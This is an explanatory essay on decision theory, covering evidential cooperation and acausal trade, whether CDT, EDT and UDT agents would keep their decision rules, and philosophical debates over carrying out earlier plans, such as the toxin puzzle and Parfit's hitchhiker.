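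So a weak correlation is enough only if it is nearly as strong with agents who have different aims. If the musicians in the example were only 0.3% more likely to switch, the forester would gain 90,000 forests and lose 100,000. Oesterheld expects to find similar reasoning among agents with very different aims, because a decision theory is a method for pursuing goals, whatever they are. He notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and the writer Brian Tomasik agree that non-causal considerations matter in decisions, but have quite different values. That is some evidence that agents can reason similarly but have different values, but it is little evidence of how often this happens among agents nobody has observed.

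Oesterheld also denies that this is a gamble on a tiny chance of a huge reward. If each ball in a box of a million has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains some blue balls. In the same way, many weak, independent links make it very likely that some agents will respond. The comparison fails if the doubt is whether distant agents' choices ever depend on ours in a way that should guide action, because that doubt applies to all of them at once and a larger universe does not reduce it.

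Another worry is that some agents might tend to do the opposite of what we do. Oesterheld answers that this can't be true of every pair in a group of three or more. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing.

ECL can work even when the agents who receive help can't return it. Oesterheld imagines a long line of people who reason alike and don't know their places in it. Each can take $2 or give $5 to the next person. Nobody can repay the person behind them, but anyone who gives has evidence that the person behind them gave too. Cooperation fails if they know their places. The first person has nobody behind her, so she keeps the $2. The second realises this and keeps his, and so on down the line. Updateless agents would avoid this by following the policy that looked best before they learned their places.

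### Dividing the gains without talking

Oesterheld argues that everyone should maximise the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' utility functions. Suppose two agents can each choose between a benefit for themselves and a slightly larger one for the other. If each gives its own utility extra weight, both may choose the smaller benefit and end up worse off than if they had given both utilities equal weight.

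Choosing the weights is harder, because utility has no natural unit. If every agent's utility were scaled to run from 0 to 1 and all agents counted equally, a millionaire who made a deal with a beggar would spend half her money on his aims and get little back, so she would do better to refuse. Oesterheld therefore proposes weights that give everyone the same expected gain from the deal, though he admits that the proposal is not yet precise.

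The right weights may also depend on when the agents choose them. In another of his examples, two agents will each control the output of a distant cake machine, but don't yet know whether it makes strawberry or vanilla. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the reverse preference. Before they find out, equal weights look fair. Once they learn that the machine makes vanilla, equal weights give all the cake to the vanilla lover, and the other agent would be better off without a deal.

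Treutlein treats the division as a bargaining problem and suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get with no deal. In one example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit that either of them spends on Alice's aims is worth 1 to her. When either of them spends s units on Bob's aims, that spending is worth √(2s) to him, so the first units each person spends are worth the most. With no deal, Alice gets 10 and Bob about 3.16. Under the Nash solution, Alice spends about 1.85 units on Bob's aims, while Bob spends 1.85 on his own and 3.15 on hers. Alice then gets about 11.3 and Bob about 3.84.

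Strangers might settle on this solution without talking because a few plausible axioms single it out. But other axioms single out a different solution, and both solutions need a baseline for what happens with no deal. The obvious baseline is that everyone pursues their own aims. Another is that both sides carry out the threats that most improve their bargaining positions, but Treutlein shows that using this baseline can leave a player worse off than if nobody had traded. Agents might also enter a commitment race, in which they rush to commit to a favourable split before thinking about the others.

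Some agents may prefer a smaller deal among themselves. Treutlein proves that there is always a division that no group would want to leave, if values add up across the universe and anyone thinking of leaving expects the worst from those who stay, short of threats. If they instead expect those who stay to go back to pursuing their own aims, there may be no such division. The assumption that values add up suits someone who wants to maximize total happiness, but not someone who cares about the average.

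Treutlein also extends Spohn's dependency equilibrium to this setting and proves that any outcome better for everyone than an ordinary equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. So under some coherent set of beliefs, each agent does best by keeping to the Nash solution. But equally coherent beliefs support many other deals, and the theorem gives agents no reason to hold any of these beliefs. Treutlein assumes that agents follow EDT and leaves open what the dependence between their decisions is and how anyone could tell whether it exists.

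### Missing and imaginary partners

Armstrong argues that doubt about whether a partner exists reduces trade twice over. Suppose each of two agents can raise the other's utility by x by lowering its own by x²/2, so each additional unit it gives requires a larger sacrifice. If both are sure that the other exists, each gives 1, loses 1/2 and receives 1, for a net gain of 1/2. If each thinks the other exists with probability q, it gives only q. It loses q²/2 and expects to receive q × q, so its expected gain is q²/2. Halving q cuts this gain to a quarter, because the partner is half as likely to exist and gives half as much if it does. Armstrong calls this the "double decrease".

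The steepness of the decrease depends on how quickly returns diminish. Treutlein finds roughly the same pattern when utility grows with the square root of the resources spent. If it grows with their logarithm, the decrease is less steep, because spending even a little on an aim that has received almost nothing adds a lot of utility.

Armstrong lists several reasons why a network of traders might be small. Agents may be too unusual for others to guess that they exist, they may have incompatible ideas of fairness, or their designers may have built them not to trade. Even so, Armstrong thinks there could be so many potential agents that a lot of trade happens.

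A more basic problem is that everything the forester believes about the musician comes from her own theory of what the universe contains. She can imagine one agent who would reward her for concerts and another who would reward her for silence. Pascal's wager has a similar problem, since many gods might reward belief and they would want different things. Oesterheld replies that the possibilities are not all equally likely, because evolution probably gives intelligent beings some concerns in common. An agent can therefore help many of them without identifying any particular species. This reduces the problem, but the agent still has to guess the values of beings nobody has met.

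The musician may also never think about the forester. ECL doesn't require him to think about her in particular, but he does have to be considering whether to help strangers, for reasons like hers. Even then, the two have different options and information, and each has to work out what the other would do while the other is doing the same. Treutlein concludes that an agent can't settle its beliefs about how others would respond before choosing, because settling those beliefs already involves making choices. Max Daniel, commenting on a draft, connected this to his doubts about whether ECL has practical implications for humans. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), where some of this research took place, says in its *Overview* of the work that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

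### Norms instead of deals

Critch thinks it is a mistake to focus on pairs of civilisations that simulate each other and strike a bargain. He argues that simulations within simulations are wasteful, and that a civilisation would do better to produce what many others value than to look for one partner. He expects agents to agree mainly on norms, such as getting others' consent before crossing their boundaries. On a cosmic scale, this would mean not visiting another civilisation without its permission.

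To show that such an agreement need not go round in circles, Critch uses Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem. Let x be "everyone keeps the norm", and as before let □x mean that a proof of x exists. The lemma is:

If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

The assumption is that everyone keeps the norm if it is provable that a proof of their keeping it would be enough to make them keep it. The proof is short:

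1. PA ⊢ x → (□x → x), by ordinary logic.
2. PA ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), because PA can prove line 1 and combine proofs.
3. PA ⊢ □x → x, from line 2 and the assumption.
4. PA ⊢ □(□x → x), because PA can recognise the proof of line 3.
5. PA ⊢ x, from line 4 and the assumption.

The lemma would work just as well if x were "everyone ignores everyone else's boundaries". It shows that agents with this kind of rule don't have to wait for each other forever, but it doesn't show that distant civilisations have such rules or which norms the rules would be about. Critch's case for respecting boundaries is informal. Cells have membranes, people have skin, and countries have borders, so almost any agent has some boundary it needs others to respect. He suspects this makes the norm easy to agree on, but he doesn't expect people or AI systems to follow it automatically.

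Norms avoid some of the difficulties of a deal between two strangers, because nobody has to identify a partner or work out an exchange rate. But if most people already accept the norms, the argument gives them another reason to keep those norms but changes few of their decisions.

*Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, makes a more ambitious case for serving many agents at once. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy, which they can spend on a private project or on something that everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values the private project a thousand times as much per unit as the shared good. If everyone chooses the shared good, each person gets a million galaxies' worth of it instead of one galaxy's worth of their private project, and so does a thousand times better. In an ordinary agreement, everyone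 would be tempted to leave the shared good to others. Under ECL, however, an agent who keeps her resources for herself has evidence that similar agents are doing the same.

How much she gains by giving depends on the ratio of correlated agents who share her public values to those who also share her private ones. Forethought suggests that with enough agents of the right kind, each dollar she gives could be matched by more than 10³⁰ others. But the authors disagree about how closely agents' values are tied to their ways of making decisions, and so about how large the ratio is. If nearly all the agents who reason like her also share her private values, the ratio is close to 1 and she gains almost nothing. The case also depends on how people respond to a better exchange rate, since someone who always spends a fixed share of her wealth on shared goods would not give more.

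### Simulating possible partners

A trader with enough computing power might be able to learn what its partners want by simulating them. *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* (Davidson, 2026) argues that a civilisation planning such trades would want to simulate worlds like ours, which may be about to develop the ability to lock in deals. The simulations would show who ends up with power once there is human-level AI, what they value and whether they want to trade. Davidson thinks that even people who ran such a simulation for entertainment would sell the information to traders. One reader called this step weak, because people produce information useful to others much more often than they sell it.

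Another reader pointed out that there are too many civilisations to simulate them all. Traders would have to study a sample and trade based on averages, so a civilisation could give nothing and still hope to benefit from the generosity of others who had never simulated it. If enough civilisations did this, trade might collapse. One answer was that if each civilisation simulates a million others, each is also simulated by a million others on average. A civilisation could then reward only those it sees being generous to the civilisations they simulate. This arrangement might be stable, but nobody in the exchange showed that civilisations would arrive at it.

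The same sceptic objected that nobody can be very sure acausal trade is possible. Every formal solution to decision theory has serious flaws and none deserves confidence, so nobody can derive acausal trade from one. The simulators might also use a decision theory that rules out such trades, or want nothing we could offer.

A defender replied that people don't need to solve ethics to know that murder is wrong, and that both EDT and UDT seem to recommend acausal trade. Even CDT might allow trade based on simulations, presumably because an agent who may be in a simulation can cause the simulator to respond. The sceptic answered that people are bad at surveying all possible solutions to a philosophical problem, and that nobody thought updatelessness was worth investigating for the first half-century of decision theory.

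The sceptic is right that agreement between a few unfinished theories does not justify much confidence, but an agent might not need much confidence to act. Treutlein mentions an argument that anyone who gives EDT some probability should take ECL into account, because so much more is at stake if EDT is right. The argument requires comparing stakes across rival theories, and it could lead someone to follow an implausible theory merely because the stakes would be high enough if it were right. It also does not help an agent work out which of its acts a distant stranger would want.

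## Would an agent keep its own decision theory?

An agent is reflectively consistent if, judging by its current decision rule, it would turn down every offer to replace that rule for free. *UDT1.01*, a 2024 post about turning UDT into a workable algorithm, gives a practical reason to care about this. Designing a decision procedure for an AI system is wasted effort if the system will replace it as soon as it can. But reflective consistency doesn't make a theory correct, since an agent with a bad theory might also choose to keep it.

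### What a CDT agent would become

A CDT agent that expects to meet Newcomb's predictor fails the test, but how much it would change itself depends on when the predictor scans it. Suppose that one predictor scanned the agent on Monday and another will scan it on Wednesday. Both are reliable, and each prepares its boxes right after scanning. The agent can rewrite itself on Tuesday, and on Friday it will choose from both pairs of boxes.

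The rewrite can still affect Wednesday's scan, but not Monday's. The agent therefore adopts a rule of taking one box from the predictor that scans it on Wednesday and two from the predictor that scanned it on Monday, although on Friday the two problems differ only in the date of the scan.

Soares and Fallenstein describe the general form of this rule, which some people call "Son of CDT". A CDT agent that can rewrite itself at time t will choose to do, from then on, whatever would have been best by a causal calculation made at t. They show what this leaves out with a twin prisoner's dilemma in four steps:

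1. The agent may rewrite itself.
2. Someone copies it.
3. Each of the two resulting agents may rewrite itself.
4. They play the prisoner's dilemma against each other.

At step 1, the agent expects a payoff of 1 if it keeps CDT, because it and its copy will both defect, and 2 if it becomes a cooperator, because its copy will cooperate too. So it rewrites itself. If it doesn't do this before the copying, then at step 3 each agent treats the other's choice as causally independent of its own. Becoming a cooperator would lower its own payoff by 1 whatever the other does, so neither changes and each gets 1. A CDT agent that rewrites itself only after the copying will cooperate with copies made later but still defect against the earlier one. Reflection alone therefore doesn't turn CDT into FDT, which recommends cooperating with the earlier copy too.

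The successor rule is more reflectively consistent than CDT. An agent using it already follows the plan that looked best at t and judges any later offer to switch rules from the standpoint of t, so no replacement looks better. An agent can therefore be reflectively consistent and still defect against an exact copy of itself.

Soares and Fallenstein object even to an agent that loses only in problems that began before it rewrote itself, because anyone who has the agent's original code can put it in such a problem. They imagine a researcher who can plant a virus that will cost the researcher and a wealthy AI system $150 million each, unless the system pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher hates risk and will plant the virus only after predicting that the system will pay. A CDT system pays once the virus is in place, because it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. If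 it could rewrite itself before the researcher got hold of its code, it would become a system that refuses to pay, and the researcher would not plant the virus.

In Soares and Fallenstein's "Retro Blackmail" version, the researcher already has the system's original code and uses it to predict everything the system will do, including how it will rewrite itself. The system can rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to plant the virus. It reasons causally that the prediction depends on the old code, which it can no longer affect. If the virus is coming anyway, a system that has made itself unable to pay will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. So it declines the rewrite, and the researcher, having predicted this, plants the virus. They calculate that a system certain of the virus would even pay $49 million to stop someone from turning it into a refuser.

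A causal theorist can reply that the system never chooses badly and was only unlucky in the code it started with. Lewis gave one-boxers the same answer, and it is no weaker here. But a theorist who gives it concedes that a CDT agent will not repair this loss on its own, however much it reflects.

Dai has described another case in which a CDT agent would not want to change its decision theory. In a population where 90% follow UDT and 10% follow CDT, agents meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma once, and nobody can tell who follows which theory. If the UDT agents all cooperate, each averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and if they all defect, each gets 1, so they cooperate. A CDT agent defects and averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Switching to UDT would reduce its average to 1.8. The CDT agent does better only because the others can't tell it apart from a UDT agent, so the case doesn't show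 that everyone should follow CDT.

### A letter about termites

An EDT agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself no matter when the copy was made, so it doesn't need to rewrite itself to cooperate. It still fails the test, for a reason related to what it learns before it acts.

Soares and Fallenstein devised the problem most people now call XOR blackmail, from the logical term for "exactly one of the two". In the version in *UDT1.01*, a house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation, which would cost its owner $10,000. An honest and reliable predictor finds out whether the house has termites and predicts whether the owner would pay $100 after receiving a certain letter. It sends the letter if either the house has termites or the owner would pay, but not both. The letter explains all this and asks for the $100. According to LessWrong's *Termite Dilemma*, Yudkowsky dislikes the name because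 this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The predictor didn't cause the infestation and doesn't threaten anyone.

| | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner who would pay** | letter comes, loses $100 | no letter, loses $10,000 |
| **Owner who would refuse** | no letter, loses nothing | letter comes, loses $10,000 |

Suppose the letter arrives. If an EDT owner pays, she can infer that the house has no termites and that she is losing only $100. If she refuses, she can infer that it has termites and that she is losing $10,000. Paying is much better news, so she pays.

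Before any letter arrives, however, being an owner who would refuse to pay is no evidence of termites. An owner who would pay loses 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $10,000 = $199 on average, and one who would refuse loses 0.01 × $10,000 = $100. An EDT owner would therefore rewrite herself to refuse, and she would spend up to $99 to do so. In Soares and Fallenstein's original example, an AI system that trades shares faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the letter asks for $100 million. A system that would pay loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for one that would refuse.

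She changes her mind because the letter creates a correlation. Willingness to pay has nothing to do with termites among homeowners in general, but the two are perfectly correlated among those who get the letter, because the predictor selected the recipients that way. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that self-knowledge doesn't help here, though it may in the smoking lesion problem. However well the owner understands her own desires, the letter and her act together show whether there are termites, so she pays even if she already knows that she will. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, because paying doesn't affect the termites.

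An evidential theorist could defend the payment by comparing people who have received the letter. Those who pay lose $100 and those who refuse lose $10,000, so the payers are richer, just as one-boxers are. This is a fair reply to the charge that paying is foolish, but it doesn't show that the theory passes the test, because the day before, the same owner would have chosen to be someone who refuses.

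*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which an EDT agent pays to stay ignorant. Experimenters will show her what is in the opaque box unless she gives them $1. If she sees inside, she will take both boxes whatever is there, and the predictor, having foreseen this, will almost certainly have left the opaque box empty. If she doesn't see inside, she will take only the opaque box and almost certainly find a million dollars. So she pays, but she would rather keep the dollar and bind her later self to take one box, which she could do by rewriting her decision rule.

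Ignorance at least changes what she does later. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case without a predictor in which ignorance changes nothing, and they think EDT looks worse there. John's captors toss a fair coin in private and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, they show him a light that has a 90% probability of being red if the coin landed tails and of being green if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure the light is red in any later round. They erase his memory after each round, and he knows he will make the same choice every time he sees red.

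John sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, he should be 90% sure that he will be tortured. If he is someone who pays, he may be in the first round, in the second round after a red light that led him to rig this one, or in the second round after a green light. In that last case, the two lights cancel out and the chance of torture is only 50%. Since he doesn't know which case he is in, he should put the chance somewhere between 50% and 90%. Paying is therefore evidence that torture is less likely, so under EDT he pays, even though paying cannot affect the coin. Before the toss, he would put the chance at 50% whichever rule he followed, so he would choose the rule of not paying to save the money.

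The example is less secure than the termite letter, as Isaacs and Levinstein admit, because philosophers disagree about how to reason after losing one's memory. On one view, John learns from a red light only that he sees red at least once, in which case paying is no better news than refusing.

### Paying after losing a coin toss

CDT and EDT agents want new rules because the calculation they use to make choices changes over time. A UDT agent's calculation stays the same. Even after the letter arrives, a UDT homeowner compares the average loss from a policy of paying, $199, with the average loss from a policy of refusing, $100, so she refuses to pay.

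The counterfactual mugging is a harder test of this idea. *Timeline of decision theory* credits it to Vladimir Nesov, who introduced it in March 2009. In it, an honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $10,000, provided it predicts that she would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads, and the predictor explains the arrangement and asks for the money.

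Handing over $100 now gains her nothing. LessWrong notes that CDT and EDT agents both refuse at this point, though both would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if someone had asked them before the toss. At that stage, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An EDT agent would therefore rewrite itself beforehand to pay. So would a CDT agent, as long as the predictor had not yet examined it. A UDT agent has no need to, because it makes the same calculation after seeing the coin and pays.

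The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate. If being an agent who pays raises the probability of the prize by g, a policy of paying is worth $5,000g − $50, so paying is better whenever g is above 1%.

The case is hard because the agent who pays never benefits. In the transparent-box problem, an agent willing to leave $1,000 behind will probably see a full box and get the million itself. Here, an agent who has seen heads knows that it cannot get the $10,000. *UDT1.01* answers that an agent should use observations to learn which of the possible situations it is in, but should still act so that things go well overall.

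Whether this is persuasive depends on what one thinks of outcomes that didn't happen. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010) bases the case for paying on the views that every outcome of a random event occurs in some parallel universe, and that a person doesn't differ in principle from an automaton that works in the same way. The predictor's model of the agent on tails is then another instance of her, and it can earn $10,000 if she gives up $100. Someone who thinks that tails didn't happen needs another reason to pay. She might appeal to the plan she would have made before the toss, though whether a rational person has to carry out such plans is a further question.

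UDT agents still use ordinary evidence, despite the theory's name. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai considers an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each ball is drawn and removed, the agent states the probability that it will be red, and the agent's score is higher the more probability it gave to the colour drawn. The best policy to choose in advance is to state the share of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red draw. A Bayesian who updates on each ball gives the same answers. The two methods differ only when what happens in one situation depends on what the agent would do in another.

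UDT chooses policies in advance and treats every run of the same decision function as having the same output. MacDermott and colleagues separate the two and show that the first is enough for the transparent boxes. A causal theorist who chose policies in advance would leave the $1,000 there, but would still defect against a twin. Soares and Fallenstein find the same division in their blackmail cases. An updateless version of CDT refuses to pay the researcher in the original problem, but it still pays one who makes predictions from its original code.

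### Dai's correction

Dai's first version of UDT chose an output for each input separately, because he assumed this would give the best policy. As he explains in a passage quoted in the discussion of *UDT1.01*, he then found an apparent counterexample, and he published a correction in February 2010.

In the counterexample, someone runs the agent twice, once with input 1 and once with input 2. Each run must output A or B. The agent gets $20 in total if the outputs differ and nothing if they match.

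| Output for input 1 | Output for input 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

On input 1, the first version of UDT compares outputting A with outputting B. The better choice depends on the output for input 2, which the agent has not settled. Both runs use the same code, but this doesn't help because the inputs differ. If the agent's reasoning treats both inputs alike, both runs output the same letter and the agent gets nothing. The first version could succeed with the right guesses about the other run, but the theory doesn't provide them.

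The corrected version compares the four policies in the table. Two tie for best, so it picks one by a fixed rule such as alphabetical order. Both runs make the same calculation before looking at their inputs, so both choose "A for input 1, B for input 2". The first run outputs A and the second outputs B.

The problem can also arise without ties. *UDT1.01* compares the agent in its various situations to a team of players with the same goal, who can still get stuck in a Nash equilibrium that is bad for all of them. A predictor who knows what the agent would do in every situation can make the payoff depend on any combination of those acts, so the only safe method is to compare complete policies.

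That method is impractically slow. Suppose an agent makes ten choices between two acts, and sees one of two signals between consecutive choices. It could face 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different situations, so it has 2¹⁰²³, or about 10³⁰⁸, policies to compare. No computer could check them one at a time, so this form of UDT defines the best choice without giving a usable way to find it.

### Consistent almost by definition

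The proof that a UDT agent would keep its decision theory is short. Let EU(f) be the expected utility of a policy f, calculated from the agent's prior, the probabilities it had before observing anything. The agent follows f*, the policy with the highest EU. If it replaced its decision rule, its behaviour before and after the change would together form some policy g. The agent judges the replacement by EU too, and EU(g) cannot be higher than EU(f*), so it never sees a replacement as better than keeping its theory.

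This proof assumes that the problem is fair in Yudkowsky's sense and that computing time does not reduce the agent's payoff. If it did, the agent would switch to a faster rule that chose the same acts.

Even with these conditions, the result is less impressive than it sounds, because it holds for every prior. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 90% probability to a world without predictors and 10% to a world whose predictor pays $10,000 to anyone who would burn $100 in the world without predictors. The agent then learns for certain that it lives in the world without predictors. A policy of burning the money is worth 0.1 × $10,000 − 0.9 × $100 = $910 under the prior, so the agent burns it. If the prior had given the predictor's world a probability of only 0.5%, the policy would have been worth −$49.50 and the agent would have kept its money, but both agents would pass the test. A UDT agent may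 therefore go on giving up money indefinitely because of a world it knows does not exist, whereas a Bayesian who updates can stop taking that world into account.

So the agent's prior matters a great deal, and UDT doesn't specify one. Cohesive decision theory, which the philosopher Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010, at least specifies the time from which to take the prior. As Isaacs and Levinstein summarise it, an agent should do whatever it would have wanted to bind itself to do at the beginning of its life, before anyone had made predictions about it. But an agent knows very little at that point, so the plan that looks best to it may be a bad one. *UDT1.01* criticises work on UDT for hiding an enormous amount of information about the environment in the prior without explaining where the agent gets it. The agent needs such information because no policy works in every environment. For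 any policy, there is a possible environment that rewards that policy and punishes all others.

In Dai's own formulation, the prior partly reflects the agent's values. A UDT agent has preferences about how a whole collection of possible worlds should turn out. In simple cases, a probability for each world and a utility for each outcome can represent these preferences. The probabilities may then express how much the agent cares about each world, and if so, evidence could not show them to be wrong.

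Uncertainty about logic is a second gap. To compare policies, the agent has to know what would follow if its own program gave a certain output, a mathematical question it usually can't answer. *Towards a New Decision Theory* leaves this to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" whose workings it does not describe, and Dai calls the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty a placeholder. An agent also makes mathematical discoveries as it thinks, and the proof above doesn't settle whether it should choose its policy as if it had not yet made them.

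Dai later raised a problem about indexical values, which refer to the agent's own place in the world. For example, a selfish woman will be copied tonight. Tomorrow one of the two women will wake in a red room and the other in a blue room. The one in the red room can keep $10 or have $30 sent to the blue room. Tonight the woman thinks she is equally likely to wake in either room, so her expected gain is $5 if the woman in the red room keeps the $10 and $15 if the $30 is sent. She therefore wants the $30 to be sent. But the woman who wakes in the red room and knows where she is will want the $10 for herself.

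If she could rewrite herself tonight, she would make both of tomorrow's women care about each other's money. That would change her values and not just how she acts on them, so a better decision rule cannot remove the conflict. UDT avoids the conflict only because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without reference to "me" or "here". But most people seem to care especially about themselves, and Dai does not know what a theory should recommend to them. One reply is that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, and that failing to do so is a mistake like continually putting off what one knows one should do. This may be good advice for the woman tonight, but it gives the woman in the red room, who made no such commitment, no selfish reason to give up her $10.

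## Must a rational agent carry out its earlier plan?

A UDT agent follows the plan that looked best before it observed anything, even when it can see that doing so will now only leave it worse off. Philosophers debated such plans long before UDT, mostly for ordinary people, who can form intentions but cannot rewrite their decision rules. In their examples, an earlier self wants a later self to do something that the later self will not want to do. The reasons for following through are much the same in each example, but they become harder to accept from one example to the next.

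### From a day's illness to a live bomb

The mildest example is the toxin puzzle, which Spohn used with smaller stakes. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined a billionaire who will pay someone $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day. The money will reach her account hours before she is due to drink, and she may keep it even if she changes her mind. Tonight she would accept a day's illness for $1 million, so she wants to be someone who will drink, but by tomorrow afternoon the money will already be won or lost, and she will want only to avoid being ill.

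She can foresee this, so she can't simply form the intention. The contract forbids outside incentives, such as hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink, as well as hypnosis and similar tricks. Kavka concluded that people can't intend whatever it would benefit them to intend, just as they can't believe whatever they would like to believe. An intention depends on reasons for the act itself, and she has no reason to drink, even though she has excellent reasons to intend to.

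The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a case with more at stake. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. She considers being left to die as bad as losing $1,000,000. If she promises to pay and would keep her promise, she loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average. If she promises but would not pay, she loses 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. In the desert, she therefore wants to be someone who will pay. Once she reaches the city, she is safe whether or not she pays, and both CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money.

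Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is exactly the same problem as Parfit's hitchhiker. The predictor provides $1,000,000 if it expects the agent to leave $1,000 behind, and the driver provides a rescue worth as much if she expects the agent to pay $1,000. Before the prediction, the agent wants to be someone who will take only the box with the million, but when she sees the money, she wants the other $1,000 too.

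Some philosophers would nevertheless pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect the framing misleads these philosophers, since one story makes death vivid and the other the abandoned cash. They also note that refusing to pay the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. This last explanation doesn't obviously help their case, because the payoffs are supposed to include everything the agent cares about. If people pay out of gratitude, their willingness to pay is no evidence that a selfish agent should.

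In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (29 June 2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes a case with the same structure as the hitchhiker's, but with nobody to repay. Everyone in the world is in a deep sleep. A predictor with 99.9% accuracy wakes only those who she predicts will cut off one of their own legs thirty years later, for no benefit. Someone who values waking more than a leg would, while asleep, want to be a person who will do it. Thirty years later, they are awake whether or not they cut off the leg, and doing it looks mad.

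*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) describes a case called Bomb, in which an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor had an error rate of one in a trillion trillion, and she left a note saying that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life and will never face another prediction.

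Anyone who sees the bomb wants to take Right and pay the $100. Before the prediction, though, the agent would have preferred a policy of taking Left even if she saw a bomb. With that policy, she would almost certainly find Left empty and pay nothing, and her chance of burning to death would be 1 in 10²⁴. A policy of taking Right would almost certainly cost her $100. Taking Left is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is worse for her than losing $10²⁶. FDT recommends Left, while CDT and EDT recommend Right.

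One of MacAskill's readers pointed out that this depends on what the simulated agent sees. If she sees an empty box, she takes Left, and the predictor leaves the box empty. A real agent who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor has made a mistake. Even UDT recommends Right in that case, because the prediction didn't depend on what she would do if she saw a bomb. The case is troubling only if the simulated agent sees a bomb too.

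### The case for being resolute

The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen thought that a rational person would drink the toxin. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains, they hold that being rational means following whichever way of deliberating best serves one's concerns, rather than always choosing the act that best serves them. Someone who always chooses the best act can't form the intention to drink, so she gets nothing, while someone who adopts the plan and sticks to it gets $1 million and a day's illness. If a person did well to adopt the plan, then on their view she is rationally required to drink.

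McClennen called this resolute choice. Gauthier had applied a similar idea to agreements in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. His "constrained maximiser", like the hitchhiker who pays, keeps a mutually beneficial agreement with people she expects to keep it, even when she could gain by breaking it. If others can tell this about her, they will offer her deals that they would not offer to someone who always maximises.

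Resoluteness is easier to defend when giving up the plan leads to regret. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can receive $10,000 for moving up one setting, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so another step always looks worthwhile. If he takes every step, he ends up with $10 million but in agony, which he considers a terrible bargain. He would do better to pick a stopping point and keep to it.

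The philosopher Michael Bratman supports this by asking whether the person will regret, at the end of the plan, having abandoned it. The man with the device will regret having abandoned his stopping point, but the woman who is paid for intending to drink the toxin and then pours it away has nothing to regret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that the man should stop, but no such agreement that it is rational to drink the toxin.

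Defenders of CDT and EDT can reply that their agents lack only a way to bind themselves to a plan. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) examines this reply through a puzzle by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Taking one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so it is always better to take the next. Eve therefore takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after ten pieces, she would get about 0.999.

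Arntzenius and colleagues concluded that nothing is wrong with Eve's decision theory and that she only lacks the useful ability to bind herself to a plan. Meacham shows that this excuse would also weaken the complaint that two-boxers end up poor, since a causal theorist who could bind herself before the prediction would get the million. He rejects the excuse, comparing it to an older excuse for theories that go wrong only when an agent can't choose at random.

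Meacham also distinguishes two meanings of "binding", which can be an extra option, like the hitman's contract, or the willpower to carry out a plan. Willpower can't help an agent who follows a standard theory at every step, because she can't both follow the theory and carry out a plan that violates it. To benefit from willpower, she needs a theory that allows her to use it, such as Meacham's own cohesive decision theory, on which an agent does what she would have wanted at the beginning to bind herself to do.

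Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly for FDT. They say that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though bound, which saves the trouble and expense of binding. They add that anyone would be delighted to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants. It would be odd if loving parents ought to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

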